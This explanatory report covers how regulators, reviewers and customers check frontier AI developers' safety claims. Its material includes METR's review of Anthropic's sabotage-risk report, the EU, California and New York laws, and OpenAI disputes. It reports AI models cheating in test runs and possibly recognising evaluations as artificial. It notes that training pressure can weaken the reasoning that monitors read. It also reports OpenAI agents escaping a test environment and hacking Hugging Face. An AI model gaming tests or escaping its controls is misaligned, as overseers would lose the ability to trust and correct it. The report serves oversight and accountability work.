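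| Limits on its abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agreed |

Keeping the ratings separate lets METR accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it, and shows where the argument is weakest. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but this is reassuring only if it would have found them had they existed. METR was unsure that it would have, because the model might have recognised the test scenarios as artificial and because the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though METR hadn't tested the two models in quite the same way.

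METR also criticised Anthropic for not saying how much misbehaviour would contradict its claims, and for making few predictions that a test could disprove. A reviewer needs no confidential information to raise these objections or the DeepMind reviewers' complaint about "severe harm". METR rated the information as sufficient for every claim in the table, so its main objections were to Anthropic's reasoning.

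### Judging the redactions

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the sabotage report and marked each with a footnote. METR read the passages and applied four tests to the removals:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the stated reason was right.
- **Balance:** whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing.
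- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements.

Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the five removals. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without much improving the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm to itself. None of the removed text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

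An ordinary reader can't make these judgements, so this part of the review is valuable even though it found little wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a reviewer's ability to read unredacted material and vouch for the redactions as a key part of moving beyond self-assessment. But the tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in private messages that was never in the report, and METR didn't review whether it should have been.

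Redactions can matter more than these did. The text hidden in the case of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included details of how Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and those details affected METR's view of what the two models could do. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the figures private, but asked it to tell readers what kind of information was missing. Anthropic added a description to the public report.

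### What private answers changed

Anthropic's answers about Opus 4.6 sometimes settled METR's objections and sometimes gave it new reasons for doubt.

| METR's question or objection | What Anthropic told METR | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model refuse AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models? | The cause, which METR doesn't disclose | METR withdrew the objection |
| Does the model write out its reasoning when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks? | It generally does | METR withdrew the objection |
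| Do the training tasks reward seeking power? | More results from automated scans, and a human check of the 4% of tasks that the scan had missed | METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor |
| Is the model similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring? | How the scale and training had changed | METR concluded that the changes might be too large |
| How good is the model at secretly completing a harmful side task? | The experiment had flaws, and the model was probably worse at this than reported | METR worried slightly less about the result and slightly more about flaws in other experiments |

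A public reader could have asked all of these questions but couldn't have answered them. She would have had to treat the first two as unresolved, and she would have accepted a test score that Anthropic had reason to question.

The 2025 review contains a stronger example. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the text may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the public text would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

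The conversations also improved the arguments. Between the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's main argument about training considered only the later stages of training, although dangerous goals could also arise earlier. METR raised its rating of that claim from "significant issues" in February to "sufficient" in March. A member of the public could have made the same objection, because it concerned reasoning in the report's text. METR's advantage here was that someone at Anthropic was obliged to read its objection and reply.

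The improvement didn't immediately reach the public. When METR (2026) published the two reviews, it recommended the February one because that review covered the report as METR had first received it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

### Public text and privileged access

Outsiders who have only the published text can find undefined terms, gaps in the logic, counterexamples and evidence that doesn't support the claim it accompanies. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument checked its sources and found that one paper, cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, also describes failures that don't require it. These are all serious objections, and a developer can't dismiss them by saying that the critics lacked access.

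Outsiders often can't tell whether something is missing from the developer's work or only from its paper. The DeepMind reviewers found no formal hazard analysis, but had to add that an unpublished one might exist. They could conclude that DeepMind hadn't published a sufficient argument for releasing the model, but not that it didn't have one. If a critic claims that no such argument exists, the developer can easily reply that it does but wasn't published.

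Access can settle that question and uncover facts that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about, but it doesn't make those facts certain. METR couldn't directly verify the computing power estimates that Anthropic gave it in 2025. It also wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

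Few reviewers get even this much access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes depth of access as a central difficulty in outside assessments and reports little agreement on how to conduct them or what to disclose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access is usually at the developer's discretion, and evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data or basic documents about how the developer trained and deployed its model.

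Everyone else then depends on how much the reviewer can pass on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours detailed reports over short summaries because outsiders can scrutinise a review only if it describes the methods, evidence and open questions. In a later report on several developers, METR acknowledged that it had left out some supporting context without marking each omission. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, however, it tried to indicate wherever private information had affected its judgement. A regulator who reads that review can therefore see which conclusions she could check herself and which she would have to ask Anthropic about.

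## What regulators can demand and how far they can use it

A regulator can ask Anthropic for the private information behind METR's review. Whether Anthropic has to answer depends on which law the regulator works under. The main laws for developers of the largest models are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
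|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | A framework and a Model Report from each developer that follows the Code of Practice; reports of serious incidents | The published framework and release report; confidential summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The published framework and release report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| What it may ask next | Anything it needs to assess compliance | SB 53 adds no power to ask, but the Attorney General can issue subpoenas | The Attorney General can investigate |
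| Whether it can test the model | Yes | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power |
| What it can order | Compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Nothing directly; the Attorney General can sue for a penalty | Nothing directly; the Attorney General can sue for a penalty |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

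### The EU's powers

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

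A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to send the AI Office a Model Report for each new model with systemic risk. In it, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had asked for something very similar. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks, so officials can read what the model wrote as well as its score.

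The AI Office gets this report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, so the AI Office may still be reading the report when customers start using the model.

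If the report leaves questions open, the Commission can use Article 91 to request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Article 93 then lets it require changes, or restrict or recall the model. But it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs people who can run a convincing test before it can give that order.

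The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so developers now risk a fine if they ignore a formal request or send an incomplete or misleading reply. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers, because the Act doesn't require it to announce its requests and obliges it to protect trade secrets in the replies. The AI Office can also hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a developer before sending a formal request. If the developer fixes a problem at that stage, there may be no public record of it.

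### What California receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When they release a model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

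The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to escape its developer's or user's control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction. The water company's dispute over its maintenance assistant would probably fall outside the law, even if the developer's claim was misleading.

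Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to assess whether the risk summaries are right.

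The office also can't sue. Only the Attorney General can, and the law doesn't expressly provide for the office to give him the summaries, though it does allow the office to send incident reports to other state agencies. He can also hear directly from employees who assess or manage these risks, because SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for reporting a danger or a violation to him. He may also be able to obtain what a developer cut from a published document, since the developer has to keep the unredacted information for five years.

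Members of the public have fewer options. They can report a critical safety incident to the office, which may review it but doesn't have to. Each release report must also include a way for people to contact the developer. The law doesn't require the developer to reply, so a link to a support page may meet this requirement.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. They also set up an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

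### Following a framework and being right about risk

SB 53 requires a developer to keep its promises and be honest about them, which is different from requiring it to be right about a model's risks. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing each new model with 100 ten-minute attempts to attack a power grid, and to adding safeguards if more than five succeed. Two succeed, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards. An outside tester later finds that the model succeeds half the time when given three days per attempt.

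The developer was badly wrong, but it followed its framework. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer might escape a penalty for calling the risk low. If it had made only 60 attempts, it would have broken its commitment even if the model were harmless.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring developers to reach the right conclusions about safety. The AI Act requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, using evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The Commission could therefore argue that ten-minute attempts were an inadequate test, even if the developer's framework allowed them. The developer would not automatically be at fault because the model turned out to be dangerous, but it would have to defend the quality of its test.

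In California, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising little. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" risks gives the Attorney General much less to enforce than an exact threshold and a list of safeguards. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but mostly leaves the content to the developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

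### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Johnston's group made the first public allegation that a company had broken this law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to its system card, this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the company was "activating the associated safeguards".

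Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued some of the required safeguards were missing. The framework called for protection against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put those measures in place before release. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

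Only the Attorney General could take the case to court, so he would have had to prove it. How much he would have had to prove depended on which reading of the framework was right.

| Question | Midas Project | OpenAI | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did High cyber capability alone require the extra safeguards? | Yes | No, only together with long-range autonomy | The framework's text, and drafts or messages from when OpenAI wrote it |
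| Were the safeguards in place at release? | Apparently not | They weren't required | Internal records from the release |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI can't show that it didn't | No, according to substitute tests and internal experts | Longer tests by someone else, against an agreed definition |

Under the Midas Project's reading, the Attorney General would need to establish only the first two points. Under OpenAI's reading, he would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied on proxy tests, confirmed by the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

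OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the system card for the same model. A company should clarify an ambiguous rule, but a clarification published with the product is weak evidence of what the rule originally meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

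SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the system card changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI would have needed to revise the framework itself, and a sentence in the card might not have been enough.

OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated the model as if it had. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but concluded that the model fell short. The difference may be justified, since the model may have scored well below any worrying level on the proxy tests. But the second judgment allowed OpenAI to leave out safeguards, so a regulator would want to see the scores and ask what score would have changed the decision.

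The Midas Project's evidence on this point was limited. It noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes it plausible that the new model could work alone for long periods, but a model can outperform all others and still fall below a threshold. Without a definition of "long-range", neither side can show whether the model met the threshold.

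OpenAI's ambiguity defence might not protect it much in court, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements but doesn't mention failures to follow a framework. If a judge accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading could excuse what it wrote about its compliance, but not the missing safeguards. That belief might still reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

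### A second allegation, easier to check

In September the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had already broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards included a tier.

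Anyone can check this by searching three system cards. The allegation also leaves OpenAI less room to argue about definitions, at least on loss of control, which falls within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary if it assessed that risk under its new framework, and if it made no assessment, it may have failed to follow the framework.

OpenAI told the reporters that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how those practices match specific legal requirements. OpenAI did publish evaluations of the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it could argue that these are the assessments the law requires. That argument would be reasonable for hacking and weapons but weaker for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the framework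 contains no assessment of that risk.

The largest penalty for three violations would be $3 million. A single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and that share shrinks as the company grows. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, so it rises with the company's size. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its word might hurt it more than the fine, especially with customers who rely on its system cards.

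### What the Attorney General did next

In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. His later public action against OpenAI has concerned a different event, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, alongside general monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California's laws, and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

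California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its precautions, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. The cover page cites much older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, and the allegation about internal policies sounds like an SB 53 claim.

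These laws let Bonta seek much more than SB 53 does. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists injunctions, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and a $2,500 penalty per defendant for each violation. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalties can't do directly. SB 53 leaves these remedies available by stating that it doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

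OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI then refused the office's request for detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says it received a "smattering" of public information, OpenAI's own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

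Even a subpoena didn't get the Attorney General answers he considered adequate within about seven weeks. A court may decide that he asked for too much or that OpenAI gave too little. Either way, by mid-November an incident in July had led to a dispute about disclosure, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

SB 53's reporting rules may also have missed the incident. A critical safety incident usually has to involve death, injury or what the law defines as catastrophic harm. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A serious break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion may not qualify.

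In August, OpenAI proposed that California widen its rules to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, an executive at another company, warned that the costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but accepted that the safeguards might also be needed.

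### Who does the checking

Legal powers are of limited use to an agency that can't judge the answers it receives. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the US federal agency NTIA, cited a Brookings Institution analysis that found many agencies lacked the authority to make companies keep or hand over models and data, as well as the technical ability to audit them.

The EU AI Office has the most staff of the bodies discussed here. In 2025 the Commission put the number at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. But they also promote AI research and oversee other parts of the AI Act, and only one of the office's several units works on AI safety. The office can call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with evaluating risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of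 control. Officials still have to know what to ask the contractors and when to doubt their answers.

California is building its expertise while enforcing the law. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026 he told Reuters about a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta, a substantial legal team for one case, but it doesn't show how many people in the office could rerun a test or read the logs of an agent's actions.

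The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November report on the law while at Oxford. Developers are hiring from the same small group. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

The two systems also set deadlines mainly for companies. A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident, and the Commission sets a deadline in each formal request. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets a deadline for the regulator to decide whether a report's conclusion is sound. An agency that falls behind can leave a claim unexamined until a newer model makes it irrelevant.

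### The case for "trust but verify"

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. The report called for policy based on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach and advises the state on how to carry it out.

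Their case begins with what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the claims, and what they learn can inform later laws. The authors call SB 53 a first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

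The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. Because OpenAI had to publish a framework and follow it, a small nonprofit could compare two public documents and allege a specific violation within days of the release. Before 2026, the nonprofit could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary promise. A law that prescribed particular tests might also have become outdated, given how quickly models have reached the limits of the tests developers use.

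But SB 53 gives the state little power to verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the bill passed, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported. The allegations against OpenAI have so far fitted ARI's description, since a watchdog group made them and the press published them.

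Another objection is that a regulator without its own expertise has to defer to the developer. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, anyone can read the framework and judge what it required. But if OpenAI's narrower reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the main evidence for that is OpenAI's own tests and experts' opinions. An official who can't design a better test can ask for the results but has little basis for rejecting them. She may only be able to check that OpenAI followed a procedure, which would make the review a formality.

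An agency can have the expertise to check a safety report without running its own laboratory. Finding the missing risk tiers took only careful reading, and many of METR's objections to Anthropic's survey concerned its wording. A few experienced readers could do much of this work for California, and the state could hire outsiders to run the tests. They would still need the model and the unpublished results, and SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to either. The Attorney General can demand documents after opening an investigation, but his office has to rely on what the developer chose to publish for a routine check of a new system card.

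## What customers can demand and test for themselves

Besides reading the published system card, a customer can try the product on its own work and refuse to pay for it. What else it can get depends on its size, what it is buying and where it operates.

| Customer | What it can obtain | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | Unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, a trial and negotiated terms, if the developer wants the sale enough | To sign, or to pay before the product passes an agreed test |
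| US federal agency | The documents and test access that federal rules tell it to ask for | To award the contract, and sometimes to keep using the model |
| Firm building on a model in the EU | Documentation that the AI Act entitles it to | To build on that model, if another would do |
| Small subscriber | The published card, and whatever it can learn by using the product within the standard terms | To renew |

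The water company is big enough to negotiate with its supplier, but the supplier didn't train the model inside the assistant and may have little influence over the developer that did.

### What the EU gives firms that build on a model

If the supplier sells in the EU, the AI Act entitles it to information from the developer. *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that intend to build on them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The supplier can therefore ask for this information before it commits to a model. According to the Commission's *Recital 101* page, firms need the information to build their products and to meet their own legal duties. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

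The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that developers must give customers. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, size, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. It doesn't include test results. The developer has to record those in separate documentation, which it gives to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask.

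The supplier could argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how often the model fails. The developer might reply that its system card is enough, or that the details are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects. Either side could be right, since the article doesn't define "good understanding". The Commission could settle part of the argument by adding test results to the list, which it can amend as technology develops. The European Commission (2025) also notes in the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice that developers may need to adapt the information over time to keep it useful to the firms that depend on it.

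The water company has no such right if it only buys the finished assistant. It gets whatever the supplier passes on.

### What US agencies ask vendors for

US federal agencies have more detailed instructions, though some have little to do with safety. The Office of Management and Budget sets the government's purchasing policy. In December, its director, Russell Vought, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), with instructions for carrying out an executive order against "woke AI". Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a large language model: its acceptable-use policy; its model, system or data cards; user guides; and a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers. A general inbox is enough for the last.

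An agency can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy, and details of any filters a reseller has added. But these requests should concern truthfulness and political neutrality. The same limit applies to the memo's strongest sanction, ending the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. An agency worried that an assistant will exceed its permissions needs some other basis for its questions. If the agency buys through a reseller, Vought acknowledges that the information it gets depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the memo mandatory policy for its own purchases. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

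An earlier memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, April 2025), is more useful for checking safety claims. It tells agencies to test vendors' systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep testing, for example every three or six months. The agency should use data that closely resembles what the system will handle in practice and that the vendor can't see, since a vendor that knew the test cases could adjust its product to pass them.

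Vendors have to give the agency enough access and time to run its own tests. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must monitor them closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or reproduce the results. The contract can't stop officials from telling others in their agency how the vendor tests its product and what it found. These rules don't cover intelligence agencies or common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as word processors.

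The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has put similar rights into a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can run automated assessments of a model's safety and truthfulness, and can suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that if the system works in intermediate steps, the vendor has to summarize the steps it records, but doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

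The clause is narrower than the June draft. As Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains, the clause applies only if the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and the government's data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The outputs that count as government data also do not include logs. An agency investigating a failure may therefore get the summary of steps but have no right to the full logs.

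### Why a developer's result may not carry over

An accurate test result may not apply to a particular customer's system. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a model's card can stay accurate while a new search tool or database connection changes the risks of the system that uses the model. The tests may also cover only part of the product. OpenAI's GPT-5 used a router to choose between several models, and its system card focused on tests of only some of them.

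Testing on the customer's own data can matter just as much. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked software from the health-records company Epic against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how likely the software was to rate a random patient with sepsis as higher-risk than a random patient without it, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The software was an older kind of predictive model, not a chatbot, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected much better warnings than it got.

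A different mix of jobs can change the result even if nothing else does. Suppose the water company's assistant makes a serious error in 0.5% of work orders for modern pipes, but in 10.5% of those for old pipes with only scanned paper records. If old pipes make up 5% of the supplier's test jobs, the overall error rate is:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%

If they make up 25% of the water company's jobs, the rate is:

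0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10.5% = 3%

The supplier's 1% would be correct for its own tests, but the water company would still get three times as many errors as it expected. A customer should therefore ask for results on each kind of job as well as the average.

### Questions for a vendor and terms to back them

A vendor can answer a customer's question honestly and later change the product, so the contract has to make the answer binding, or at least give the customer a remedy when it stops being true. Private buyers can borrow terms from the federal rules.

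| Question | Contract term that gives it force | Federal model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version, tools and safeguards did you test, and will we get the same ones? | A description of the system the customer is buying, and written notice before it changes | 30 days' notice before a material change, such as a new model |
| How often will it fail on our jobs, and what counts as a failure? | An agreed definition, sample and maximum failure rate | Contracts that specify the performance an agency needs |
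| May we test it with cases you haven't seen? | Access and time for testing, before purchase and after each important change | Regular testing on the agency's own data |
| What will you do if we find more failures than you claimed? | A deadline for a reasoned answer and a correction, with a right to suspend use or return to the old version | Suspension at any time; agencies may require a return to the previous version |
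| How can we leave? | Export of data in standard formats, help with the move, and no penalty if the vendor failed to correct a fault | Export, migration and deletion duties in the GSA clause |

The first term is harder to enforce when the vendor doesn't control the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor remains responsible even though it may depend on the developer to tell it about changes and security incidents. If the developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days after hearing of it to tell the agency. A material change that weakens safeguards or performance must be reported within seven days. The supplier can warn the water company only if the developer warns the supplier first, so the water company should ask what notice the developer has promised.

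Notice of a change also doesn't show whether the old test results still apply, so the company needs time to repeat its tests before it takes effect. A right to return to the previous version won't help if the developer has already stopped running it. In that case the company needs to be able to suspend the assistant and do the work another way while it looks for a replacement.

Leaving can be expensive too. The GSA clause caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, even when the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings. A customer may have the right to leave but be unable to afford it, which weakens any objection it makes. Small subscribers can rarely negotiate such terms, but they can keep their own copies of important data, avoid long commitments and rerun a few of their own cases whenever the product changes.

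### Nine failures in 300 jobs

Suppose the supplier states that the assistant makes a serious error in 1% of work orders. The engineer runs the assistant on 300 jobs picked at random from last year's records, with the tools and settings it would have in normal use. Two experienced planners check the results and find nine serious errors. A 1% rate would produce about three.

If the assistant's true error rate on the company's jobs were 1%, the chance of nine or more errors would be:

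P(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.004, where *k* runs from 0 to 8

The sum is the chance of getting zero to eight errors. A result this bad would therefore occur only about 0.4% of the time if the claim held. This is not the chance that the claim is true, which also depends on how believable it was before the test. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.4% to 5.6%.

The engineer can now write to the supplier that the assistant made serious errors in 9 of 300 randomly chosen jobs, and that a 1% rate would rarely produce so many. She can ask the supplier to explain the difference or stop using the 1% figure for the company's work. She hasn't shown that the supplier invented the figure, or that the assistant is unsafe, since the company's own planners may make serious errors in 4% of jobs.

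The supplier could fairly question what she counted. If three of the nine errors only delayed a repair by a day, the supplier might not consider them serious. The remaining six would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because a 1% rate would produce six or more errors about 8% of the time. The supplier could also ask whether the errors were independent. If five of them came from the same wrong map, the company has found one fault five times, and the calculation no longer applies.

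The supplier might also have measured its own rate imprecisely. Suppose it found five errors in 500 test jobs, so that the two tests together produced 14 errors in 800 jobs. If both had the same underlying error rate, at least nine of the 14 errors would fall among the company's 300 jobs about 4% of the time. That still suggests a real difference, but less strongly than the earlier 0.4%, which treated the supplier's 1% as exact.

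The supplier's best reply might be that eight of the nine errors involved old pipes, which were rare in its tests. Both figures could then be right, but the company would still have the old pipes. Whether the explanation is enough depends on what the supplier promised. If it only reported a 1% error rate in its own tests, it can defend the figure and add a warning about old pipes. If the contract promised an error rate of no more than 1% on the company's jobs, the supplier has to fix the problem or accept the contract's remedy.

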